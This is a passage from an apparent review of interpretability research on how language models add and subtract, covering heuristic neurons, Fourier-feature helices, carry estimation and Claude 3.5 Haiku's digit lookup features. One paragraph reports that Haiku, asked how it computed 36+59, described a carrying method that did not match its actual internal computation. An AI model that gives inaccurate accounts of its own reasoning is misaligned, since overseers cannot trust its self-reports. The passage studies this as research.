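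Some heuristic neurons raise tokens that have no obvious connection with the condition they respond to. One in layer 16 responds when the first number is at most 100, but the tokens it raises most are 922, 169 and 322. Nikankin and colleagues call such neurons indirect heuristics, as opposed to direct heuristics, which raise the relevant answers themselves. They assume that indirect heuristics supply information to neurons in later layers.

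### Sorting neurons into rules

By looking at activation patterns, Nikankin and colleagues arrived at five types of rule:

- Range: one of the two numbers, or the result, lies in an interval such as 150 to 180.
- Modulus: a number or the result leaves a given remainder, for example 2 when divided by 5.
- Digit pattern: certain digits have fixed values, for example a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place.
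- Identical operands: both numbers are the same. In subtraction, such neurons raise the answer 0.
- Several results: the neuron raises two to four unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7. This type occurs only in division.

An algorithm then compares every important neuron with every rule. For example, of the roughly 45,000 subtractions of numbers up to 300 with no negative answer, about 4,200 fit the rule "the result is between 150 and 180". The algorithm finds the 4,200 subtractions for which the neuron is most active and counts how many fit the rule. If the share is at least 0.6, it labels the neuron with that rule, and one neuron can get several labels. For direct heuristics, the algorithm first multiplies each activation by the score that the neuron's value gives to the correct answer. In Llama3-8B, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation got at least one label.

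A threshold of 0.6 is stricter for some rules than for others. A neuron unrelated to the result would score about 0.09 on the rule that the result is between 150 and 180. An unrelated neuron would score about 0.5 on the rule that the first number is even, because half of all prompts meet that condition. The algorithm also tries many rules, including over a thousand digit patterns alone. Nikankin and colleagues had no correct labels to check against, so they estimated by hand how many false matches and missed matches each threshold produced, and chose 0.6 on that basis.

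The labels can also be too coarse. The algorithm labels one subtraction neuron in layer 29 as responding to results divisible by 8, but the ten answers it raises most, among them 192, 384 and 336, are all divisible by 16. Divisibility by 16 was not among the candidate rules. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge the general limitation that people chose the rule types, which may differ from the distinctions the model makes. The unlabelled 9% may follow patterns that nobody has recognized.

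Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) got similar results in a partial replication, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* They applied the same algorithm and threshold to Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models, mainly to compare symbols with word problems and code. For addition, subtraction and multiplication, 94–100% of the neurons important in all three formats in Llama-3-8B got a label. This supports the reliability of the labelling, but the replication has the same biases because it uses the same algorithm.

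### Removing the rules

If the labels are right, removing the neurons for a rule should mainly lower accuracy on prompts that fit the rule. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by setting all neurons with a given label to zero and measuring accuracy on 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that do not. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95% on the prompts that fit, and it fell less on the others.

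About two thirds of answers stayed correct after an entire rule was removed. One reason is that every prompt fits several rules, and the remaining ones still support the right answer. Another is that some neurons don't respond to every case their rule covers. For instance, a neuron labelled as responding to an even first number may stay inactive for 226.

The second experiment used the prompt to choose which neurons to remove. For "226 − 68 =", it removed the neurons that best match the rules that apply to 226, 68 and the answer, 158, and compared this with removing the same number of neurons whose rules do not apply. Removing the matching neurons did far more damage in all four models. The labels therefore predict which neurons matter for which problem, and this is the best evidence that they capture something the model uses.

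The experiment is weaker evidence about how the model finds the answer, because it uses the correct answer to choose the neurons and so removes those that favour 158. Any mechanism needs neurons that write its answer into the residual stream, and removing them would also break a model that had reached 158 by applying the column method correctly.

Nikankin and colleagues also asked why the mechanism fails on some prompts. They compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answers correctly with 50 that it gets wrong. The heuristic neurons' combined contribution to the right answer's score was slightly higher on the prompts the model got right. Too few applicable rules cannot explain the failures, because the failed prompts had more matching heuristic neurons on average.

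This difference is small, comes from a small sample, and nearly restates the failure, since a wrong answer always means that the right one had less support than some competitor. The wrong answers might be more informative. If range neurons have blurred edges, the model should confuse answers on either side of an edge, and many of its errors should be off by exactly ten or a hundred.

### How the rules develop in training

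A bag of rules in a finished model might have replaced something more systematic or developed alongside it. To find out, Nikankin and colleagues used Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. They examined copies at every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the first with good arithmetic performance by their standard, to the final step, 143,000.

The final heuristic neurons appeared gradually during training. At earlier stages, the neurons that would last to the end accounted for an average of 79% of all heuristic neurons' contribution to accuracy. At every stage, removing from each layer 25 heuristic neurons that matched a prompt brought accuracy close to zero on prompts the model had previously answered correctly. Nikankin and colleagues therefore think it unlikely that the model also had an algorithmic mechanism.

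This seems reasonable for Pythia, but Pythia is a poor model in which to look for such a mechanism. After full training it gets 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, so it never learned a reliable general method. Llama3-8B might have developed differently during training. The experiment also has the same weakness as the earlier knockouts, because the neurons it removes may only output an answer that also depends on other components.

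### Are enough rules an algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorized sums. The claim that they don't use memorized sums is well supported, at least for Llama3-8B. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 is active on thousands of different subtractions, and only 3,200 neurons are enough to cover about 45,000 subtractions. The mechanism still involves memory, and Nikankin and colleagues describe it as a combination of many memorized rules. It belongs somewhere in the middle of the continuum between reasoning and reciting that Wu and colleagues proposed.

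The first half is harder to establish, because a set of simple rules can be an algorithm. The results from 0 to 999 fall into 100 bands of ten, and each result ends in one of ten digits. That makes 110 rules, and each result fits exactly two of them. For 158, these are "between 150 and 159" and "ends in 8". If every rule applied in exactly the right cases, the 110 together would always give the right answer. An electronic adder also consists of small parts that each respond to a simple pattern, and it carries out an algorithm.

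A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can repeat a step only a limited number of times while producing one token. Whatever it computes in that time can be described as a fixed set of conditions. Calling the computation a "bag of heuristics" therefore rules out very little unless the phrase implies some limit on how the rules work together. A procedure would count as an algorithm, rather than a loose collection of rules, if its conditions were exact, its steps passed intermediate results to each other, and it extended to longer numbers.

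#### Exact conditions

A rule for a range of results is hardest to make exact at the edges of the range. For example, 226 − 76 is 150 and 226 − 77 is 149, so a rule for results from 150 to 159 has to take account of the last digits, which is a form of the carrying and borrowing problem.

Llama3-8B's accuracy of 97% on addition and 96% on subtraction suggests that its rules are good but not exact. *Modular Arithmetic* reports 100% for the same model on additions and subtractions without carries or borrows. The comparison is rough because those prompts also included a worked example and used only three-digit numbers. The difference is consistent with rules that become unreliable when there are carries, but it is equally consistent with a column method that sometimes loses a carry.

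#### Passing results on

The knockout experiments treat the heuristic neurons as an unordered set, so they show that the neurons matter together but do not test whether some compute an intermediate result that others need. The labels do not settle this either, because they describe when a neuron is active, not how its input came to have the relevant property. In the addition counts of Naganna and colleagues for Llama-3-8B, 79% of the labels name a property of the result, such as its range or one of its digits, and the rest name properties of the two numbers being added.

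Perhaps, then, many heuristic neurons only write out an answer that other components have found. If so, different operations should share neurons, since one that helps to write a number with a 6 in the tens place would be useful whichever operation produced the number. The important neurons for two operations do overlap, by 54% on average (shared neurons as a fraction of all neurons in either set). Nikankin and colleagues call this relatively low, but about 140 of the 200 important neurons in each layer are shared, whereas random sets would share about three.

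The timing inside the model limits this argument. The head that delivers the first number is in layer 16, and the answer starts to become readable in the same layer, which leaves hardly any room for a separate calculation to finish before the heuristic neurons begin. Since 200 neurons per layer are enough to keep faithfulness high, most of the calculation must take place among them. It is still unclear how they are connected, and in particular whether those in layers 16 to 20 produce a specific intermediate result, such as a carry, that later ones use.

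*Addition in Four Movements* offers relevant but inconclusive evidence on this. Probes on the instruction-tuned version of Llama3-8B could detect carries in three-digit additions almost perfectly by layer 19. The paper interprets the order in which different kinds of information become readable as a sign of computation that resembles a step-by-step method. But the sum also becomes almost perfectly readable at layer 19, so the carry does not clearly come before it. Any mechanism that adds correctly will make the sum readable at some point, and the paper acknowledges that its evidence is correlational.

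*Modular Arithmetic* proposes that heuristic neurons are more organized than the phrase "bag of heuristics" implies. It found groups of neurons in Llama3-8B that each affect mainly one digit of the answer, and it suggests that some heuristic neurons are parts of these groups. For example, a neuron for results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 may instead track the last digit, which must be 4 or 9. Similarly, a neuron for results from 200 to 290 may track the hundreds digit.

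A small follow-up looked at the 20 neurons in each group and layer that were most sensitive to their digit. Many showed patterns like those in the original study, usually of a type that suited the group. For example, a neuron for even results was in the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. Such matches are less surprising than they seem, because the selection favoured neurons sensitive to digits. The proposal also fits some rules badly. Whether a result lies between 150 and 180 depends on more than one of its digits, and whether it is divisible by 8 depends on its last three.

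#### Longer numbers

The column method works for numbers of any length, whereas a rule such as "the result is between 150 and 180" applies to only one range of answers. Nikankin and colleagues did not test answers above 999, because these need more than one token in Llama 3 models. *Addition in Four Movements* reports that the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B gets 99.7% of three-digit additions right, 95.5% with four digits, 93.2% with five and 95.3% with six.

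A six-digit number is two tokens of three digits each. For random numbers, the right-hand halves produce a carry about half the time, so a model that ignored the carry would get about half the sums wrong. The model must therefore add the halves and usually include the carry, which amounts to column addition with three-digit columns. It may still use partial rules within each column, and also to detect the carry, since "the right-hand halves add up to more than 999" is itself a range rule. So the same model can follow something like a general procedure across tokens and use a bag of heuristics within each token.

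*Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* studies multiplication and reaches a similar conclusion to Nikankin and colleagues by a different method. It tracks which digits of a long product models learn first. Models quickly learn the first and last digits but struggle with the middle ones, which closely matches how well simple shortcuts based on a few input tokens predict each digit. The paper concludes that models learn a hierarchy of increasingly complex mappings between symbols instead of the multiplication algorithm. The match with the shortcuts is stronger evidence for this than the difficulty with middle digits alone. The middle columns of long multiplication combine the most partial products and carries, so a model that used the correct method but made occasional mistakes would also do worst there.

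Tokens limit the original conclusion in another way. Nikankin and colleagues note that people's arithmetic methods depend on splitting numbers into digits, while the models they studied receive and produce several digits at a time, so models with one-digit tokens might work differently.

They infer from the lack of an algorithm that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture. This inference concerns answers that a model gives immediately, without writing out steps. Liu and colleagues tested reasoning models, which do write out their steps, and found that they could solve even ten-digit additions in base ten when given repeated attempts. At each step, such a model may need only partial rules that are reliable on short sums.

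## Numbers as positions on circles

A heuristic neuron that responds to results ending in 8 needs an input that repeats every ten numbers. Language models contain such inputs, called Fourier features. A Fourier feature represents a number $n$ by two values,

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

for some period $T$. The two values are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and adding 1 to $n$ moves the point by $1/T$ of a full turn. With a period of 10 the circle is like a dial with ten marks, and 7, 27 and 137 share a mark because they end in the same digit.

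### Adding by turning

On such a dial, adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 27 + 35, with four periods:

| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 35 | Sum of the angles | What it says about the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 360°, or 0° | even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | remainder 2 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 432°, or 72° | ends in 2 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 126° | 223.2° | 62 (or 162, 262 and so on) |

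The circle of period 100 could identify any sum below 100 if the angles were exact, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 36° on the circle of period 10. If noise can shift the angle by up to 10° either way, the long period only places the answer between 59 and 65. The short periods give the last digit, 2, and 62 is the only number in that range that ends in 2.

This procedure has no carrying step. On the dial with ten marks, 7 + 5 goes past the top and stops at 2. The circle of period 100 adds 27 and 35 as whole numbers, so its result already includes the extra ten. But the rough size of the sum has to be right to within five, or the answer will be off by ten.

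The network stores cosines and sines, not angles, so it has to combine them with a formula such as

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

and the matching one for the sine. For period 10, 27 is at (−0.31, −0.95) and 35 is at (−1, 0). The formulas give (0.31, 0.95), which is the position of 62. They require products, and the residual stream only adds vectors, so some layer has to multiply or do something equivalent.

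To choose an answer, the model can give each candidate $c$ a score that is highest when $c$ matches the sum $s$ on every circle:

$$\mathrm{score}(c) = \sum_T \cos\frac{2\pi(c-s)}{T}$$

With the four periods above, 62 scores 4, 61 and 63 each score 1.12, and 52 and 72 each score 3.81. A model that worked this way would confuse 62 with 52 much more easily than with 61.

### Rough size and last digit in GPT-2 XL

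In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found this kind of computation in GPT-2 XL. They first gave the model extra training (fine-tuning) on sums of numbers up to 260, worded in five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93". Each number and answer was a single token. The fine-tuned model got 99.74% of new sums right.

To see what each layer contributes, the researchers converted its output into scores for all possible answers and broke those scores down into waves of different periods. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raises the scores of all even numbers, and the attention part of layer 40 mainly contributes waves with periods 5 and 10. Most MLP layers also favour numbers close to the correct answer, 108. The five largest waves in the final scores are enough to rank 108 first. The model's best guess gets close to the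 answer before it becomes exact. Between layers 20 and 30, it is usually wrong but often within ten of the answer.

Zhou and colleagues then removed either the short-period waves (periods up to about ten) or the longer-period ones from the layers' outputs. The table gives the percentage of sums the model still got right.

| Removed from | Long periods removed | Short periods removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
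| Attention only | 99.1 | 78.4 |
| MLPs only | 35.9 | 98.1 |
| Both | 5.9 | 27.1 |

Without long periods in the MLPs, the model still got the last digit right, but its answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. Without short periods in attention, its errors were all smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention mainly determines remainders such as the last digit.

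The bottom row shows that these roles overlap. Removing short periods from the MLPs alone lowers the score by less than two points, but removing them from the MLPs after removing them from attention lowers it by another 51. So the MLPs also supply information about remainders, but the model hardly uses it as long as attention works. This is the backup problem that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, and testing one kind of layer at a time would not have revealed it.

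GPT-2 XL trained from random weights on only these sums reached 94.44% accuracy. It had no Fourier features, and its wrong answers were all within 2 of the correct one, as would be expected from a model that estimates the size of a sum well but computes its last digit less reliably. The much smaller GPT-2 reached 53.95% from random weights. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the pre-trained model's token embeddings and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs.

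They attribute this improvement to the Fourier features in the embeddings. This is plausible, but pre-trained embeddings contain much other information about numbers, and the experiment transferred all of it at once. Fine-tuning does not create the features, since GPT-J and Phi-2 show waves with the same periods when they add without fine-tuning, given only four worked examples in the prompt.

### The helix and the Clock

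In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models, none of them fine-tuned, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B did far worse in tests by Nikankin and colleagues, who used numbers up to 300. Kantamneni and Tegmark also added an instruction to the prompt, which raised accuracy considerably.

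They propose that the residual stream at the token for a number $a$ is roughly

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$, which they fit to the model's activations, turns these nine values into a full activation vector. A point that circles while it also advances along a line traces a helix, so they call this a generalized helix. They chose the first three periods because these stood out in the activations. They chose 100 partly for its strength and partly because they assumed that a base-ten number system would make it important.

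To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on a sum with a different first number, replaced the activation at that number with the helix's prediction for $a$, and measured how much the score of the correct answer for $a$ rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. The circles without the line gave 6.83, the best general-purpose nine-dimensional summary (from principal component analysis) gave 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms gave 3.09. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked for the rest, while one fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no effect, so the result doesn't come from an overly flexible formula.

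GPT-J also represents numbers along a straight line, which is simpler than using circles. The line fits the numbers from 0 to 99 with an $R^2$ of 0.997, but when Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers along it and took the nearest result, they got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. They suggest that models use circles as a safeguard against imprecise representations.

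On their account, GPT-J, which has 28 layers, computes 27 + 35 in four steps:

1. It represents 27 and 35 as helix positions at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix position of 62.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that position into scores for the answer tokens.

They call this the Clock algorithm, after a method that earlier researchers found in small networks trained on remainder arithmetic.

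The evidence for the last two steps comes from the layers' inputs and outputs. From layer 14 to layer 18, the outputs match the helix for the sum increasingly well, and they affect the answer mostly through later layers. From layer 19 on, the MLPs affect the scores more directly. GPT-J gets 80% of the sums right when all but 4,587 of its neurons, about 1%, are fixed at their average values. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the input to each of these 4,587 neurons with terms for $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ at the four periods. When the modelled inputs replaced the real ones, the neurons kept about 75% of their performance.

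#### What the account leaves open

The helix does not explain the missing quarter. A larger gap in the explanation is the third step, where the model does the addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use formulas like the one for $\cos(\alpha+\beta)$, but they could not isolate this computation in the model.

This gap matters because most of the other evidence concerns how the model represents numbers. A model that had memorized 62 as the answer to 27 + 35 could still represent 62 as a position on a helix. The neuron results make memorization unlikely, because one small set of waves describes a neuron's input across all 10,000 sums, but they don't show that layers 14 to 18 add angles.

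The account also fits some models and tasks better than others. At the last position, the helix for the sum explains less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. In GPT-J, the helix does worse than the general-purpose summary on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$. GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers differently, with a sharp break at 100, so the helix describes only a limited range of numbers.

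Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, narrow down the missing step in Llama3.1-8B. Just before the MLP of layer 18, they could swap in the first or second number from another prompt, and the model's answer changed accordingly. After that MLP this largely stopped working, but they could now swap in the sum. So a single layer does much of the combining. Within it they identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, that fall into groups, each of which computes the sum for one period. (The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours.)

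Each of Llama's neurons multiplies two terms, and the angle formulas consist of products, so a single neuron could in principle approximate one of these products. But when Feucht and colleagues changed the sum by rewriting the Fourier features directly, they had to make the features ten times their normal size. They take this as a sign that the features alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

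### Closer measurements of the shape

An apparent circle for the last digit of the answer may really reflect circles for the last digits of the two inputs, since these determine it. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested for this in the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark had used. They searched the last position in two-digit additions and multiplications, at five layers per model, for many quantities, including digits, carries and sums. For each quantity, they tested whether a probe could detect it, what shape it formed, whether the shape survived when they removed related quantities, and whether the model's output depended on it.

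In all 338 cases with a clear winner, the best shape was either a torus (a product of two circles) or what Kumar and colleagues call a ribbon, a helix whose radius changes with the number. This does not refute the earlier helix, which had four periods, because the only helix among the candidates had one. Kumar and colleagues describe their result as a refinement.

In 81% of 1,330 cases, the evidence for a shape became weaker once the related quantities were removed. These shapes are called inherited. Digits of the answer and carries never had a shape of their own, but that result was almost guaranteed, because removing everything that determines a digit tends to remove the digit too. Inherited shapes affected the output about as often as the others (42% against 41%), so the result is more a reason to be careful about what a circle represents than to doubt that models use circles.

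Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all four tests. Removing the directions that a shape occupies lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, which is 61% of the 12.6-point drop from removing all the directions the probe found. For addition, the share was 70% in GPT-J, 43% in Pythia and 32% in Llama. Llama's low share agrees with the weaker fit that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in that model.

All of these studies use numbers that fit into one token. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead studies sums of three ten-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B, which has one token per digit. It describes the carry that the model has to predict at each digit with a "carry potential" $\Phi$. For a given column, $\Phi$ is the sum of the parts of the numbers to the right of that column, divided by the column's place value. In 123 + 392 + 136, the parts to the right of the hundreds column add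 up to 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, so $\Phi$ is 151/100 = 1.51. Rounding it down gives the carry, 1.

In the last layer, the activations form ten clusters, one for each output digit. $\Phi$ orders them smoothly within and between clusters, as if the model estimated the size of the carry and then rounded it. Most errors occur when $\Phi$ is close to a whole number, where a small error in the estimate changes the carry. Adding random noise to $\Phi$ with a standard deviation of 0.05 reproduces the pattern of errors fairly well ($R^2 = 0.80$).

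An intervention supports this explanation. When Wen and colleagues pushed activations in the direction of a higher or lower carry, the digit changed by one. Activations near a boundary needed a smaller push. The model also seems to represent the total of the current column more accurately than the carry into it. Combining a probe's reading of the column total with the true carry gave the right digit 96.0% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the true total and a probe's reading of the carry.

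As in the single-token case, the model has a fairly exact part and a continuous estimate of size, and the estimate causes most of the errors. But 0 and 9 are far apart in Qwen's last layer, whereas on a circle of digits they would be neighbours. Activations in that layer mostly reflect the digit the model is about to write, so earlier layers could still contain circles. Wen and colleagues rely mainly on probes and two-dimensional maps and have not traced the circuit that computes the carry.

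### Where the decimal periods come from

The last digit of a number in base ten repeats every ten numbers. It also determines whether the number is even and what remainder it leaves when divided by 5, because 2 and 5 divide 10. It does not determine the remainder after division by 3 or 7, and neither of these is among the dominant periods. In base nine, the last digit repeats every nine numbers and determines the remainder after division by 3. The periods 2, 5 and 10 therefore come from the way people write numbers rather than from the quantities themselves.

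This trace may come from the training text or from the way models split numbers into tokens. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found spikes at 2, 5 and 10 in every pre-trained system it examined, including transformers, language models with other architectures, and the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues) reports that number embeddings from different model families are largely interchangeable. But *Convergent Evolution* found the same spikes in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. The count probably has these spikes because people write round numbers more often than others.

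A spike is poor evidence that a model can tell last digits apart. For example, a number $n$ can be written as $r + 10m$, where $r$ is its last digit (27 has $r = 7$ and $m = 2$), and represented by the single value $Ar + Bm$. With $A = 1$ and $B = 0.01$, numbers that end in 7 lie close to 7. With $A = 1$ and $B = 10$, the value is $n$ itself, so numbers that end in 7 are spread out among all the others. The total strength of the waves that repeat every ten numbers is the same in both cases, but a linear probe can read off the last digit only in the first. Fu and colleagues prove that such waves are necessary for a linear probe to succeed but not sufficient, however strong they are.

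Networks trained on the same text show this difference. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger periodic signal than a transformer, but probes for the last digit scored about 0 on the LSTM and 85 on the transformer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

*Convergent Evolution* reports that exchanging the numbers in one passage for those in another, so that they lost their connection to the surrounding words, lowered the transformer's score from 85 to 29. Replacing every number with a random one, while keeping the overall frequencies, lowered it to chance. The spikes remained in both cases. So number frequencies are enough to produce spikes, but usable last digits require text in which numbers appear in meaningful contexts.

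These models represented each number up to 999 as a single token. The token for 27 doesn't show that it shares a digit with 37, so the models must have learned this from the text. Models can therefore develop decimal periods without splitting numbers into digits.

Tokenization does matter when a model learns nothing but addition. With one token per number, "27 + 35 = 62" is a relation between three arbitrary symbols and would look the same in any notation. Models that Fu and colleagues trained on such sums did not reliably develop periodic features, and probes for remainders stayed near chance. This probably also explains why the GPT-2 XL that Zhou and colleagues trained from random weights had none. With nine-digit numbers, split into three tokens of three digits, each token of the answer has to satisfy

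$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the carry, 0 or 1. Now the training data does depend on the notation. Because $1000 = 2^3 \cdot 5^3$, the task favours features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and probes for these remainders were nearly perfect.

Decimal periods can therefore come from either source, and ordinary training text is enough to produce them. The most direct test would be to change the base in which the training text writes its numbers, but none of these experiments does so. If the explanation is right, a model that learned addition in blocks of three base-nine digits would work with remainders after division by 729, or $3^6$, and should develop periods of 3 and 9 instead.

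### A general procedure for one base

If the account of GPT-J is broadly right, the model's method of addition is more systematic than looking up stored sums. The model uses the same circles for all 10,000 pairs of numbers, and one group of layers builds an intermediate result that another group uses. The method therefore meets one of the conditions for an algorithm that the knockouts of heuristic neurons did not test. It meets the condition of exactness less well, because its estimate of size is approximate, and it does not by itself extend to numbers of more than one token.

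In base nine, the correct answer to 27 + 35 is 63, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over. The tokens are the same as in base ten, so a model that put them at their usual angles would get 62. To get 63 by the same method, it would need a circle of period 9 for the last digit and one of period 81 for the size. It could also convert the numbers to decimal (25 and 32), add them on its decimal circles to get 57, and convert that back to 63, but it would need another mechanism for the conversions.

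A model with only this mechanism would add in base ten whatever base the prompt names. It would score zero on the base-nine sums of Wu and colleagues, and so would a model that had memorized every base-ten sum. The drop in accuracy would show that both models depend on base ten, but not which one had memorized its answers. Base-ten sums of rarely seen pairs of numbers could separate the models better, since the circles should still work there and memorized answers should not.

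## Digit tables, and whether the three internal accounts are rivals

Anyone who adds on paper has memorized that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found facts of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The facts appear as lookup features, each of which responds to a particular pair of digits and promotes the corresponding digit of the answer.

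### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues used a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, in place of Haiku's neurons. It was trained to reproduce the output of Haiku's MLP layers from 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a single prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influences the others and the answer. To label a feature, they recorded its activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

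For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", two paths lead to the answer:

- Size: features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds one for "the sum is near 92".
- Last digit: a feature for a number that ends in 9 feeds one for adding such a number. This feeds the lookup feature for 6 and 9, which in turn feeds "the sum ends in 5".

Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two paths together give 95.

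Neither path carries a 1, because the estimate of size already includes the extra ten, as it does on the circle of period 100. A model with a good enough estimate of size therefore needs no separate carry for two-digit sums, which weakens one objection to the known circuits. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* calls the carry an essential part of the addition algorithm, and therefore questions whether those circuits are unique and faithful to what models do. The objection is stronger for long numbers, where an estimate that is right to within five is much harder to produce.

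When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, add the tens. The features that produced the 95 were the same as before, so Haiku's explanation is right about the digit fact but wrong about the rest. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that models learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in their training text, and learn to do arithmetic through a separate process.

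Anthropic's researchers also intervened on this sum in Haiku itself by reversing features, that is, setting them to the negative of their normal activation. Reversing the features for a number that ends in 6 changed the answer to 98, which kept the 9 in the tens place, and left the size path mostly intact. Reversing the lookup feature spread the answer over a range of about five numbers. These experiments support the separation of the two paths better than they support any explanation of the particular wrong digits. Adding 9 to 9 would explain the 8 in 98, but the same kind of explanation fails for the final 9. Reversing its features gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would give an answer ending in 2.

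### The same digit fact in a citation

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, one period starts at minute 6 and the earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number should be about 45. In a table of costs, the amounts rise by $8,970 a row, from $26,880 to just over $35,000.

The most surprising case is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Haiku correctly predicts that the volume appeared in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit. Suppressing the original feature also changed the prediction, mostly through its effect on the features for the sum.

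Haiku can also use a digit fact without outputting the result. For "(4 + 5) * 3" it answers 27. The features for 4 + 5 promote 9 as the answer. When other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the features for 4 + 5 also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result. The graph suggests that one component passes a result to another here, while the knockouts of heuristic neurons could not show whether that happens.

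This reuse rules out the simplest kind of memorization. The entry for 6 and 9, in either order, applies to 200 of the 10,000 two-number sums, as well as to the tables and citations. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how Haiku recognizes that a citation calls for addition and how it recognizes which numbers to add.

### What the replacement model leaves out

The features belong to the replacement network, which reproduces Haiku imperfectly. Lindsey and colleagues add the difference back as "error nodes", which influence the graph but have no interpretation. They also copy Haiku's attention patterns for each prompt, so the graph shows which information attention moved to the equals sign but not why. They then prune the graph and group similar features by hand. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present their cases as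 a biased sample of successes.

The interventions make up for some of this, though less than it may seem. The procedure holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so the direct effects before that layer must agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output, such as the change to 1998.

The design of the replacement network may itself favour lookup features. A feature there switches on when a weighted sum of its inputs is high enough. If the two numbers $a$ and $b$ contribute separately, that sum has the form $f(a,b) = p(a) + q(b)$, and it follows that

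$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four terms. Suppose a feature should be active, with $f$ above zero, only when the sum is 5. Then both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right is positive too, and the feature is wrongly active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No such feature can recognize a sum in one step. It needs an intermediate layer, and lookup features are one way to provide it.

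Llama's neurons multiply two terms, so this constraint doesn't apply to them. A Llama model could therefore do arithmetic without a digit table, but a replacement network trained on it might still show one.

An independent test gives this worry some support. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 Small and studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Earlier work had found neurons that suppress years before the given one and promote years after it. The transcoder recovered relevant features, but some were much narrower. One affected the answer only when the given year ended in 11, and Goodfire compares such features to special-case lookups. However, the researchers chose the features from only the 1711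 prompt, and they think more prompts might produce a cleaner circuit.

Other results make the features look less artificial. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many features were copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. These copies typically made up about half or more of all feature activations in late layers but were rare in early layers. The other features varied more between training runs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of plain neurons can be as small and as faithful as circuits made of learned features, though its main test was grammar. A lookup feature may well be a copy of a single neuron, but nobody outside Anthropic can check this for Haiku.

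### Swapping one digit of the answer

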